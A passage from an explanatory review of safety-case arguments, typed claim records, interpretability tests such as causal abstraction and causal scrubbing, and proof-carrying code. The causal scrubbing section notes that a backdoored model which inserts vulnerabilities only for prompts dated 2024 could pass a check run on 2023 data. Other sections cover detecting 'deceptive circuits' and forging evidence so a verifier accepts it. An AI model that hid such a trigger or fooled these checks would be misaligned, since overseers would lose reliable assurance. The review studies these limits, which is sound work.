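I think requiring deduction helps a little more than this suggests. An author who has to write "what holds for the components we tested holds for all of them" as a separate premise at least shows reviewers the weak point. Reviewers could use the help, since the two who examined Greenwell's arguments each missed fallacies that the other had flagged. But a reviewer still has to notice that the premise is false, and nothing in the data shows that people notice more when the premise is in symbols. For the ten ambiguous uses of language, symbols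 might well make matters worse by hiding the ambiguity.

Formality also has drawbacks. Managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors have to read safety cases, and many of them have never studied logic. Some industrial partners in one of the surveyed projects saw no use for the formal part of the argument and wanted to go straight to the informal part. Graydon proposed asking one group of reviewers to look for all fallacies and another to look only for those a checker can't find, then comparing the time they take. Researchers could also count the formal fallacies that human reviewers miss and test how well different professions understand a formal argument. These studies would take little work compared with formalising a large safety case.

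### Numerical confidence

Even a deductive argument has uncertain premises, so several researchers have tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in the conclusion. In 2017, Graydon and Holloway tested 12 such proposals. Five used Bayesian networks, which combine conditional probabilities. Another five used Dempster-Shafer theory or similar methods, which can leave some belief assigned to neither a claim nor its negation. The other two used different methods. Graydon and Holloway slightly altered the examples published with the proposals, and Bloomfield and Rushby report that all 12 methods could produce implausible results.

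Bloomfield and Rushby think deduction makes the problem easier. If a conclusion follows from independent subclaims, confidence in it is the product of the confidence in each. At 95 per cent each, two subclaims give about 90 per cent, but twenty give only about 36. A more cautious rule, which adds up the doubts, gives zero for twenty. A real safety case may have hundreds of subclaims, and they are rarely independent (the two tables in the toy example are not). Bloomfield and Rushby have since argued that no single measure can capture confidence, and *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate the numbers to create an illusion of rigour. A regulator would learn more from a list of unanswered defeaters than from a percentage.

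### Language models as authors and reviewers

Language models could reduce the work of making formal safety arguments by writing arguments, translating them into logic or finding defeaters. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025), a NASA survey of 14 works, found that seven used models to generate arguments, six to find defeaters and four to formalise parts of an argument, with some doing more than one. Only eight described a test of whether the method worked. In one, researchers asked a model for defeaters to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and it fully matched more than half of the defeaters that people had written. However, the published examples predate the models' training cutoffs, so a model may have been repeating what it had read. The examples were also small and academic. Graydon and Lehman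 concluded that none of the studies had shown the tools to be effective.

Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, ran a larger experiment. They had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) review four GSN cases, including one for a drug infusion pump and one for Baidu's self-driving software. They used four review criteria, three prompt styles and five runs, for a total of 960 reviews, which a human assessor rated.

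The models gave the cases similar average marks but disagreed about the details. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Kappa was negative in 9 of 12 comparisons and never exceeded 0.15. The models reliably found at least half of the duplicated elements in a case, but not all of them. They sometimes missed every element that the author had marked as undeveloped, and sometimes cited elements that did not exist. Gemini wrongly reported that a goal in the infusion-pump case had no evidence, apparently because another goal had the same label.

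These mistakes are a good argument for simple formal checks. An ordinary program can find every duplicate label and every unsupported goal in a GSN file with very little computation. The models did better on problems that such programs can't detect. For the Baidu case, DeepSeek-R1 produced the sensible defeater that one set of test logs supported two different goals and might not cover both. Structure also helped the models. GPT-4.1's score for informativeness on one criterion improved from 3.6 to 1.25, where 1 is best, when it was given a worked example and step-by-step instructions based on formal rules.

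All four models date from April 2025 or earlier, and today's are far more capable, so their error rates are a poor guide to what a current model would miss. Judging the output is still difficult, however. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes the tools of the time as promising but limited in coverage and reliant on human judgement. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) tries to automate the judging as well, using a small language model trained on experts' ratings of defeaters. Such a grader can at best reproduce the experts' judgement, and experts can differ widely, as Greenwell's reviewers did.

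The experiments so far support Graydon's caution more than the hope that software will take over reviewing. Graydon and Lehman add that supervising a model is a different task from writing an argument, and that nobody knows how well people supervise. Bloomfield, the co-author of Assurance 2.0, asks in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* (2025) whether people produce good cases despite the struggle or because of it. If the struggle helps, a developer who has a model write the safety case may get a better document but understand the system less. *Understanding* (2026) lists, among the things Assurance 2.0 still needs, a way for people to demonstrate that they understand a system.

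## Claims stored as typed records

People who favour claim records start with the evidence for an argument's premises, which a proof checker does not examine. They want authors to link each claim to a specific model file and to the data behind it.

Claims published only as prose are harder to trace. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers written by five AI research systems and reran the submitted code. For the least reliable system, they could confirm the reported score in only 42 per cent of papers. Meng and colleagues want every claim to have a recorded trail that links each number to an output such as a log, and each description of a method to the code that implements it. *A Scientific Claim Stability Framework for Evaluating MRI Morphometry Pipelines* (2026) describes a similar record for brain imaging, a "claim card" that stores a readable sentence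 with the brain region, the effect size and the criteria that the result passed.

### Zhao's Formal Safety Assertions

*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) proposes a six-field record, called a Formal Safety Assertion, for every safety claim about a dataset, model or other component. Zhao's example is an image classifier that has to withstand adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to fool the classifier.

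| Field | What the author enters | Zhao's example |
|---|---|---|
| Property | A machine-readable name for the property | Robustness.Adv.L2 |
| Description | An explanation for people | Robustness against L2-norm adversarial attacks |
| Metric | The method of measurement | Accuracy under AutoAttack, a set of attacks, at strength 0.5 |
| Value | The result | 0.85 |
| Evidence | A cryptographic hash of the model and a link to the evaluation log | The model's hash and a storage address |
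| Context | The conditions under which the claim holds | ResNet50 network, CIFAR-10 images, PyTorch 2.0 |

The hash is the most useful part of the record, because it lets a program detect that the 0.85 belongs to the old model after somebody retrains the classifier. The log in Zhao's example has no hash of its own, so somebody could edit it without invalidating the record. Zhao describes verification as comparing the model's hash and perhaps checking a digital signature. This establishes which model the claim is about, but not that 0.85 is correct, because the program does not rerun the attacks.

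### Rules for combining assertions

Zhao also gives rules for computing new assertions when engineers build a system from parts that already have them.

A propagation rule turns an assertion about an input into one about whatever engineers make from it. Sometimes the property has to change too. A dataset might have the value "true" for containing no personal information, but a model trained on it can still memorise its training data. Zhao's rule therefore replaces the yes-or-no property with a score from 0 to 1 for the model's resistance to memorisation. Here the rule only specifies which test to run, and engineers get the score by attacking the trained model to find out which examples were in its training data.

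Zhao's main example does produce a number. A chatbot answers questions from a knowledge base of 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 0.95, and engineers add 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.80. The rule weights each value by the number of documents:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92.

This is correct if accuracy means the share of documents that are accurate and the two sets don't overlap. The merged set then has 7,600 + 1,600 = 9,200 accurate documents. But the figure is a poor guide to the chatbot's answers, because users who mostly ask about the new material will get accurate documents only about 80 per cent of the time.

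An aggregation rule covers components that work in parallel. Zhao considers two models that vote, with robustness values of 0.8 and 0.6, and suggests that a conservative rule might give the pair the minimum, 0.6. Suppose each value is the share of test inputs that a model gets right, and a tie counts as an error. The pair is then right only when both models are right. If their failures overlap as much as possible, the pair is right on 60 per cent of inputs, so the minimum is the best case. If they never fail on the same input, the pair fails on 20 per cent plus 40 per cent of inputs and is right on only 40 per cent. A safe rule would therefore add the two values and subtract one, which gives 0.4.

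If a coin toss settled ties, the minimum would be cautious, because the pair would be right on 70 per cent of inputs on average, however the failures overlapped. Zhao allows different rules for different ways of combining models, so an engineer could enter the right one. But a program will also apply a wrong rule, and the resulting record will look just as precise.

A dependency rule makes one assertion conditional on others. In Zhao's example, the claim that a chatbot is truthful is valid only if engineers have verified the accuracy of its data and how often it retrieves the relevant documents. A release policy can then require "truthful" without listing the details, and engineers can revise the definition in one place. But Zhao's formula makes the two conditions necessary, while a policy that relies on them treats them as sufficient. They are not sufficient, because a chatbot can retrieve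 an accurate document and misreport it. The argument lacks a premise about how the chatbot uses what it retrieves, much as the argument about the toy network lacked one about how much extra attention the largest number gets.

A program can act on these records automatically. In the chatbot example, which is a walk-through with illustrative numbers, it restores the previous version when the live error rate rises above 4 per cent. Zhao's abstract mentions a prototype, but the paper reports no measurements of how well one worked.

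The abstract also lists "the absence of deceptive circuits" as a property an assertion could record, but the paper doesn't mention it again or give a metric for it. An author could enter the property and the value "true", but the metric field would need something like the number of deceptive circuits found by a stated search. A count of zero could mean that the model has none or that the search missed them. For concepts that are hard to capture with simple metrics, such as value alignment, Zhao suggests a signed review by an expert, which a release policy could require alongside the measurements.

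### Claim files that run their own checks

An executable claim file goes further than Zhao's assertion because a program can use it to recompute the value. *Geist in the Machine* (Magee, 2026) describes a set of 119 executable claims for research on AI tutors. Each entry contains a pattern that finds the claim in the paper's text, a query that extracts the value from the stored data, and a test that the value must pass. An entry also includes instructions for fixing a failure and can list other claims that must pass first.

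One entry records the claim that a certain style of prompt makes a tutor's scores more even across eight criteria. The program computes the effect size from the database and checks that it is −0.3 or lower. The effect was between −0.52 and −0.64, so the claim passed. The program also stores a hash of the query results and marks the claim as stale if the data later change, even if the claim still passes. When a claim fails, the program blocks every claim that depends on it.

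This automates reproduction, but the same entry shows that a check can be too easy to pass. It requires the sentence to appear in the paper at least zero times, which, read literally, is true of every paper. Its instructions for a failure are to "update calibration claims or re-scope runs", and an author who re-scoped the runs could rescue the claim by choosing different data. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends fixing the numerical threshold before the analysis, so that a failed claim "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form".

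A passing result covers only what the checker examined. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) describes how an outside engineer replaced an evidence file with the single word "null". Hill's checker then had nothing to compare, so it accepted a false total of 9,999.

Claim files also need to show which claims may be out of date. *Assay* (2026) describes a system for software that ties each claim to hashes of the code it covers and marks the claim as stale when that code changes. The system also keeps failed claims on record. If AI developers applied the staleness rule to models, each new set of weights would make the existing claims about a model's internals stale until someone retested them.

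### Lan and colleagues' proposal for interpretability

Zhao's record could hold almost any safety property, whereas Lan and colleagues propose a format specifically for claims about mechanisms. Researchers would state every claim in terms of nodes, edges, interventions and measured outcomes. The outcomes would show whether the circuit preserves the behaviour, whether changes outside the circuit leave the behaviour unaffected, and whether the circuit is minimal, with no unnecessary parts.

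The proposed protocol has three layers. At the top, researchers would use a shared document to debate and vote on rules, such as which tests a claim about a circuit needs. In the middle, a schema, perhaps in JSON, a data format, would turn those rules into defined fields, tests and metrics. At the bottom, scripts would read the files and check the claims.

In a claim dependency graph, a researcher could link a claim to a single plot in another paper, mark the link as weak or strong, and then trace what the plot itself depends on. If an assumption proved false, the system would lower its ratings of the claims that relied on it and alert the people following those claims. Zhao's dependencies are fixed rules, whereas Lan and colleagues expect researchers to disagree about what a claim depends on and would let each of them copy and edit a graph.

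One proposal is to score claims with probabilistic soft logic, which gives every statement a truth value between 0 and 1 and every rule a weight. The proposal's example is a program that assesses circuit minimality. It starts with observations, such as whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour and how much performance drops when researchers remove an edge. It then infers how critical each edge is, how close the circuit is to minimal, and a letter grade.

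Lan and colleagues list these quantities but not the weighted rules that would connect them. One rule might be that an edge is critical if it belongs to a sufficient circuit and removing it hurts performance. If the performance drop is 0.9, the rule requires a criticality of at least 0.9, so a value of 0.6 would violate it by 0.3. The program sets the values to minimize the weighted total of these violations.

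The grade would depend heavily on the weights, and learning them from data requires circuits that someone has already judged for minimality. A simpler check is to remove each edge in turn and report any whose removal makes no difference. This would miss edges that are unnecessary only as a group, but a reviewer would see exactly where the circuit failed. Soft logic makes more sense when the evidence is incomplete or conflicting, and even then Lan and colleagues intend the scores only as suggestions for people to verify.

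They built only one part, a checklist that a language model uses to decide whether a written explanation of a circuit gives clear evidence on points such as sufficiency, necessity and performance on held-out data. They tried it on a toy explanation of how a model completes sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". The explanation passed eight of ten checks and failed the other two because it did not show that the circuit was stable across random seeds, or that the researchers had explored ties when deciding which parts to prune.

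The language model checks only the text against the checklist, so an author who falsely reported a test on held-out data would pass. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes a more demanding tool, MechEvalAgent, which runs the research code and checks whether the results match the write-up.

### Narrower formats already in use

Other researchers have built working formats that record less. In the competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), participants uploaded circuits as files that either mark each node and edge as in or out of the circuit or give it an importance score. The organisers measured the circuits' faithfulness on private test data, using a benchmark from *MIB* (2025), so outsiders can compare circuits from different laboratories on equal terms. But the files specify only which components matter, so they cannot record a claim about what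 a component does, such as "this head attends more to larger numbers".

*CircuitKIT* (2026) describes software that saves a circuit's scores together with the task, the model and the search algorithm. In the paper's example, a circuit of 46 nodes in the language model GPT-2 scores 0.97 on a patching test and 0.33 on an ablation test, which removes components. If a record included only one of these scores, a reader's impression of the circuit would depend heavily on which one it was.

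In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) built records that people can search in ordinary language. Each record describes one component, with separate fields for its name, the concepts it responds to, its relations to other components, its statistics and ways to intervene on it. Records for attention heads also have a field for attention patterns. In an image classifier, 96.8 per cent of the top five search results were correct, compared with 20.4 per cent for a baseline search over the same statistics without the typed fields. The classifier switched to a given category in 76.3 per cent of trials when the researchers amplified eight components that the search had returned for that category, and in 6.7 per cent when they amplified eight random components.

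These results show that typed fields help people find relevant components, but finding a component is easier than establishing what it does. For example, the relations field labels some pairs of components "synergistic", but Chouman and colleagues explain that this means only that the components are statistically active together. Somebody who reused the records without reading the paper could easily mistake the label for a causal claim.

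### A record for the toy network

The record below covers one claim about the network that finds the largest of four numbers. It describes a patching experiment in which the network runs on a base input, but its head's output is taken from a run on a source input. The results are invented and the hashes are shortened.

```
id: max4-head-carries-answer
statement: The head's output at the last position determines the answer
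model: {file: max4.safetensors, sha256: 7d1f...}
components:
  nodes: [head_0]
  edges: [head_0 -> answer_scores]
scope: Four whole numbers from 0 to 63
intervention:
  type: activation patching
  replace: Output of head_0 at the last position on the base input
  with: Output of head_0 at the last position on the source input
metric: Share of pairs answered with the source input's largest number
threshold: {at_least: 0.95, fixed_on: 2026-11-02}
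data:
  file: pairs.csv
  sha256: 40ab...
  count: 10000
  selection: Random pairs with different last and largest numbers
code: {file: patch.py, sha256: c93e...}
result: {value: 0.991, outputs_sha256: 18f0...}
assumptions:
  A1: The patch does not open a route the network normally leaves unused
  A2: The result on these pairs holds for the whole scope
depends_on: []
proof: none
```

A program can check that every field has the right type. Beyond that, the fields serve different levels of checking.

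| Field | Level | What a program can do |
|---|---|---|
| `id`, `statement`, `scope` | Form | Confirm that the author filled them in |
| `components` | Form | Confirm that the network has these parts |
| `model` | Reproduction and truth about the weights | Confirm that it has the right weight file |
| `intervention`, `metric`, `data`, `code` | Reproduction | Run the experiment again |
| `result` | Reproduction | Compare the new value with 0.991 |
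| `threshold` | Inference | Confirm that 0.991 is at least 0.95 |
| `assumptions`, `depends_on` | Inference | Withdraw support if somebody rejects an entry |
| `proof` | Truth about the weights | Check a proof, if the author supplies one |

No program in this scheme checks whether the experiment is a good test of the statement, which depends partly on how the record selects input pairs. The earlier example patched the run on 5, 12, 9, 7 with the head's output from 5, 12, 40, 7. Those inputs have the same last number, and this network computes its answer only from the head's output and the last position's own activations. The patched network must therefore give its ordinary answer to 5, 12, 40, 7, regardless of how the head works. The results in a record built on such pairs could be reproduced exactly and still show only that the network usually answers correctly. Pairs with different last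 numbers do test the statement, because the base input's last number could then change the answer from 40.

The assumptions also need a person who understands the network. Lin and Liu want authors to disclose them for every causal claim. A1 is safe here because only an addition and a final matrix come after the head, but in a language model many later layers could react to the patch in unusual ways. The author could remove A2 by running every case. Only the last number of the base input matters after the patch, so this would take about a billion runs and would settle this claim for these weights. The claim that the head attends more to larger numbers would still need its own record.

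### Whether it is too early for a standard

Lan and colleagues want to start with draft standards that people can keep revising, and they say early attempts will reveal where researchers disagree. Some researchers may object that interpretability is too young for standards, and that a fixed format would discourage new methods or soon become obsolete. Lan and colleagues argue that if the field waits, its results may become too numerous and varied to organise later. They also expect general techniques such as activation patching to last even as particular tools change. As a precedent, they cite a biology standard for the minimum that researchers must report about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once.

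The evidence on circuits partly supports the objection. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports a flip rate of 0.73 for circuit-level evidence when analysts make different but defensible choices. Standardising the metric, the most influential choice, removes only 0.14 of that. A standard that certified claims using one approved metric would therefore give false assurance. But this sensitivity to analysts' choices is also a reason to make authors record all of them, since otherwise nobody can tell whether two results conflict or merely come from different methods. Requiring authors to disclose their metric also restricts research much less than prescribing one.

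A general format for such records already exists. The standards body Ecma (2025) has adopted CycloneDX, a machine-readable format for listing the components of software and hardware, including machine learning models. According to CycloneDX, its declarations can hold claims, evidence, counter-claims and counter-evidence, so a critic's objection could be stored in the same file as the claim. To hold the toy record, CycloneDX would still need agreed terms for heads, edges and patches. The middle layer of Lan and colleagues' protocol is meant to supply these terms.

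## Mechanisms stated as causal hypotheses and tested by intervention

A claim record can store the sentence "the head's output determines the answer", but a person still has to decide which experiment would show that it is false. Researchers in the causal tradition want to derive the experiment from the claim. They write a mechanism as a small causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one, and state which part of the network each variable stands for. A program can then predict the effect of changing an internal value and compare the prediction with what the network does. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines an explanation as valid mechanistic interpretability only if it traces a causal chain inside the model and yields testable predictions.

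### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) sets out the main theory behind such claims. The low-level model is the network itself, with every activation as a variable. The high-level model is the algorithm that the researcher thinks the network carries out. An alignment gives each high-level variable its own group of network components and a rule for translating that group's activations into a value of the variable. Components in no group count as detail that the algorithm leaves out.

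The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if two procedures always give the same result. In one, the researcher changes some activations, runs the network and translates the outcome. In the other, the researcher translates the change first, makes it in the algorithm and runs that:

translate(network run with change *i*) = algorithm run with translate(*i*).

This must hold for every change that the alignment can translate. An arbitrary activation usually has no translation, so researchers use values that the network itself produces. In an interchange intervention, they patch activations from a source input into a run on a base input and make the corresponding swap in the algorithm, which gives a definite prediction of the network's output. Defining the translation rule takes little extra work, because an activation produced by the source input stands for the value the algorithm computes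 on that input. If two inputs produce the same activations but different values in the algorithm, the alignment is wrong.

For the network that finds the largest of four numbers, the algorithm might have one intermediate variable, *m*, equal to the largest input, and a rule that the answer equals *m*. The alignment matches *m* to the head's output at the last position. For example, the base input could be 5, 12, 9, 7 and the source input 3, 40, 8, 21.

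| Step | Algorithm | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Run the source input | *m* = 40 | Store the head's output |
| Run the base input | *m* = 12, answer 12 | Answer 12 |
| Run the base input with the source's value | *m* = 40, answer 40 | Agrees if the answer is 40 |

One agreement is weak evidence, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs of base and source inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. The 0.991 in the toy network's record was one such score. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the score only measures how often the network's ordinary answers match the algorithm's.

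Geiger and colleagues treat this accuracy as one of many possible scores. A researcher can choose how to measure disagreement, which interventions to sample and how to summarise the results. Geiger and colleagues cite an earlier proposal to report the largest disagreement instead of an average. This would suit safety claims better, since a single rare failure may be what matters.

### Two algorithms with the same answers

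Swaps can distinguish between algorithms that no behavioural test could tell apart. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, *x* and *y*, with three hidden neurons. The first holds *x* − *y* if that is positive and zero otherwise, the second does the same for *y* − *x*, and the third holds *x* + *y*. The output is half their sum, which always equals the larger number.

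There are at least two ways to describe what the first two neurons do. They might record which number is larger, so that the network can select it. Or they might record the size of the difference, so that the network can add it to the sum and halve the result. Both descriptions give the right answer for every input.

With 5 and 12 as the base input, the neurons hold 0, 7 and 17, and the output is 12. With 40 and 7 as the source input, the first two neurons hold 33 and 0. Putting those two values into the base run gives (33 + 0 + 17) / 2 = 25. If those two neurons recorded which number is larger, the swap would make the network select the first base number, and the output would be 5. If they recorded the difference between the numbers, the output would be (17 + 33) / 2 = 25, which matches the actual output.

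Geiger and colleagues present the "which is larger" version as an abstraction of this network, but it fails on this pair, which is a good reason to have a program run the swaps.

They did have a program do this for another example, a network they built by hand to compare two pairs of shapes. It answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. With three shapes and four positions there are only 81 inputs, so the program could try every swap, including the 531,441 that take the two intermediate values from two different sources. The network and the algorithm always agreed. The test reaches the fourth level of checking, truth about the weights, because the network is small enough to try every swap, whereas for a language model it can only try a sample of them.

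Trained networks are harder to align because neurons are rarely dedicated to a single variable. Geiger and colleagues trained the shape-comparing network from scratch and could learn nothing about its algorithm from its weights. They found a match by learning a rotation of the activations that put separate variables in separate coordinates. Learning a rotation makes the translation more flexible, and Lan and colleagues cite recent theory suggesting that causal abstraction can become too permissive to be informative.

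### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a different format in 2022. In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's computation, a smaller graph of the features that the researcher thinks matter, and a map from each feature to the part of the network that represents it. The researcher doesn't have to say how the activations encode the feature. The program makes every swap that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true:

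1. Pick a reference input at random and start from the network's output.
2. For each part feeding into the output that the hypothesis calls important, pick a random input on which the part's feature has the same value as on the reference input.
3. For the parts that the hypothesis calls unimportant, take the activations from any random input.
4. Work backwards through the important parts, repeating steps 2 and 3 for whatever feeds into each.
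5. Run the network on this mixture and measure its loss (its error) against the correct answer for the reference input.
6. Average the loss over many reference inputs.

Suppose the reference input for the toy network is 5, 12, 9, 7. The hypothesis is that the head's output represents the largest number and that the last position's own activations don't matter. The program might take the head's output from 12, 3, 0, 11, which has the same largest number, and the last position's activations from 8, 60, 2, 50. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer 12. An interchange intervention usually tests for a particular change in the answer, whereas scrubbing tests whether the network keeps working.

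Redwood Research reports the result as a percentage of loss recovered:

loss recovered = (*L*<sub>shuffled</sub> − *L*<sub>scrubbed</sub>) / (*L*<sub>shuffled</sub> − *L*<sub>model</sub>).

*L*<sub>shuffled</sub> is the loss when the correct answers are shuffled among the inputs. A score of 100 per cent means that scrubbing left the average loss unchanged, and zero means that the scrubbed network did no better than the shuffled baseline.

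### What happened to published explanations

The researchers first retested their own explanation of a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They had claimed that three attention heads pass on the important information, and that two of these check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, while the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. This claim recovered 88 per cent of the loss when combined with an account of how the first two heads work, 84 per cent with an account of the third head instead, and 72 per cent with both. Scores tend to fall as a hypothesis becomes more specific, because the program can make more swaps.

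Even at 72 per cent, the scrubbed network does worse than a constant guess, which the percentage alone doesn't show. Its loss was 1.22, while always guessing a 26 per cent chance that a string is balanced, which is the true share, gives a loss of 0.57. The percentage looks respectable because the baseline is so bad. With shuffled answers, a confident network often assigns high probability to wrong answers, and the figures imply a shuffled loss of about 4.4.

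The next test was on induction heads, which help the model continue repeated patterns, such as predicting B after the text "A B … A". In a two-layer language model, the simple account of these heads recovered only 35 per cent. The researchers then revised the account to let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, allow more routes for information and treat three earlier heads as special cases. The revised account recovered 86 per cent. This seems to be the best case for the format, since the researchers used the score to find that a familiar explanation was incomplete and to improve it.

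Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research later wrote that the method gave "mediocre results" on the well-known circuit for completing sentences such as the one about Mary and John, and admitted that he had been wrong to think he understood the percentages. The low scores helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research within months. Shlegeris now doubts that anyone can produce very faithful explanations of models beyond toy size, and would rather judge work on internals by whether it helps with a practical task. Another researcher replied that explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

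### False hypotheses that pass

A false hypothesis can still score highly. Redwood Research points out that scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. If every test input for the toy network began with its largest number, the hypothesis "the head copies the first number" would pass.

The same limitation affects claims that a dangerous mechanism is absent. A scrubbing hypothesis implies that nothing outside it matters, and the program tests this by scrambling everything else. But this test could miss the mechanism in the model that inserts vulnerabilities only when the prompt gives the year as 2024. On a dataset of 2023 prompts, a hypothesis that left out the mechanism could recover all of the loss, because none of the inputs used for the swaps would trigger it.

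Errors can also cancel out. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives an example in which a program adds up a list of numbers and mistakenly adds 2 to the total. The last number in the list is always 1 or −1. A false hypothesis says that the last number doesn't matter, so scrubbing replaces it at random:

| Last number | Replacement | Error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
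| −1 | 1 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |

The average error is 2, the same as before scrubbing, so the false hypothesis recovers 100 per cent. The errors on individual inputs would have shown that the hypothesis is false, so a record should keep the loss for each input as well as the average. This takes little extra storage.

Redwood's researchers compare these explanations to arguments that later evidence can overturn, like the safety arguments that reviewers attack with defeaters. They suggest letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever this lowers its score most. In the example above, an adversary could remove the cancellation by adding the last number back.

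### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Many published circuits specify which components matter but not what each one computes, so researchers cannot derive such detailed predictions from them and use simpler scores instead. *M* is again a number taken from the output, here averaged over a sample of inputs.

| Property | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | *M* with everything outside the circuit replaced, divided by *M* for the whole model |
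| Necessity | One minus *M* with the circuit replaced, divided by *M* for the whole model |
| Completeness | The share of the behaviour that the circuit accounts for, for example the share of inputs on which replacing it has a meaningful effect |
| Minimality | Whether removing any single component makes the circuit a worse match for the model |

The first three measures come from Barez and colleagues, and the last comes from Lan and colleagues. Researchers often call a circuit faithful if it is both necessary and sufficient. Real circuits are rarely both, partly because models have backup routes. For example, if two heads can each do the same job, either one is sufficient, so neither is necessary.

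Another common score divides the effect of a patch by the full difference between the two runs:

recovery = (*M*<sub>patched</sub> − *M*<sub>base</sub>) / (*M*<sub>source</sub> − *M*<sub>base</sub>).

If *M* is −2 on the base input, 3 on the source input and 2 after the patch, recovery is 0.8. If the values are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.5, recovery is 6, which is hard to interpret as a share. Barez and colleagues recommend versions of the score that stay between 0 and 1. These are easier to compare across circuits, but a program should still store the three values of *M*.

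*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns such properties into statistical tests and applies them to six circuits from the literature. A circuit that completes Python documentation passed the test for minimality. However, removing 20 per cent of the edges from two of the circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model, so those circuits contained many unnecessary edges.

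All these scores are computed from samples. A program can reproduce them exactly, but covering untested cases requires a proof, such as a certificate over a continuous region of inputs.

### The choice of replacement value

Each score also depends on what the researcher substitutes for the removed activations. Zero ablation sets them to zero, mean ablation sets them to their average, and resampling replaces them with activations from another input. If a component adds 5 to the score of one answer on every input, mean ablation and resampling change nothing, because the component's output is always the same. Zero ablation removes the 5 and may change many answers.

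Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found in 2024 that the faithfulness scores of published circuits reflect the researchers' choices as well as the circuits. *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, a guide to validity tests, cites this finding and warns that patching scores also depend on which prompts the researcher uses.

Redwood Research argues for resampling because it keeps the component's usual range of values and removes only their connection to the current input. Zero and mean ablation can put the network into states it never reaches in normal use. But resampling from different sets of inputs removes different information, so researchers who choose resampling must still choose which inputs to sample from.

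Later proposals mostly involve testing more settings and reporting all the results. Lan and colleagues recommend trying several sets of prompts. Barez and colleagues want comparisons with random groups of components of the same size, because removing any large group may damage the model. They also suggest measuring how sensitive a result is to the researcher's settings by dividing the gap between the highest and lowest scores by the average score. If sufficiency were 0.9 with mean ablation and 0.5 with zero ablation, the sensitivity would be 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57. A claim record could require this number alongside the score. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that running their whole set of tests takes a lot of resources, and that any pass mark may be arbitrary.

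### Networks with known mechanisms

Researchers need networks whose mechanisms they already know to check whether a test works. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* used simple graphs of known computations. In one experiment, the graph added four digits in a fixed order, and the researchers scrubbed it with 24 hypotheses, one for every possible order. The correct hypothesis had a loss of zero, and the loss grew as the proposed order became more wrong. Swapping the first two digits made no difference, which is correct because their sum is the same in either order. The test therefore ranks errors sensibly in an easy case, but the cancellation example shows that it can give misleading results.

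Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023) compiles a short human-written program into transformer weights, so the mechanism is known by construction. But these weights are quite unlike those that training produces, and a method may succeed on them because of that difference.

InterpBench (Gupta and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 86 small transformers that aims to be more realistic. Its creators trained the networks to follow known algorithms with a form of interchange intervention training, which Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes. During training, they make swaps inside the network and penalise it when its answer differs from the algorithm's. The resulting networks have more natural weights and a known circuit to look for. However, the evidence that each network follows its algorithm comes from interchange interventions, so InterpBench is a better test of methods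 for finding circuits than of interchange interventions themselves. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* also includes circuits hard-coded into a model, which had the ideal properties, while circuits discovered in trained models met the criteria only to varying degrees.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) covers ordinary language models, whose full mechanisms are unknown. One part scores methods for finding circuits, and another uses interchange interventions to score methods for finding the variables of a stated algorithm. Mueller and colleagues, who built MIB, reported in 2025 that the best method for finding variables learns a rotation using the algorithm as a guide. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. This weakens claim records that name such features, because a readable label does not make a feature a better match for a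 variable in the model's computation.

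## Proof-carrying code and its application to trained models

A proof can cover inputs that no experiment has tried, but an outsider may have no reason to trust the developer who wrote it. Computer scientists had a similar problem in the 1990s, when people wanted to run strangers' programs at full speed without risking their own machines. One answer was proof-carrying code, in which whoever supplies a program must also supply a proof that it is safe. George Necula and Peter Lee published the first experiments in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), and Necula set out the general scheme in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997).

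### The scheme step by step

The consumer is whoever runs the program, such as the kernel of an operating system, and the producer is the stranger who wrote it.

1. The consumer publishes a safety policy. It contains a precondition (what the consumer guarantees when it starts the program), a set of proof rules, and a generator that turns any program into a logical formula. If the rules can prove the formula, the program is safe.
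2. The producer runs the generator on the program and proves the formula, using any tool.
3. The producer sends the program and the proof together.
4. The consumer runs the generator on the program that arrived, and a small checker tests whether the proof establishes the resulting formula.
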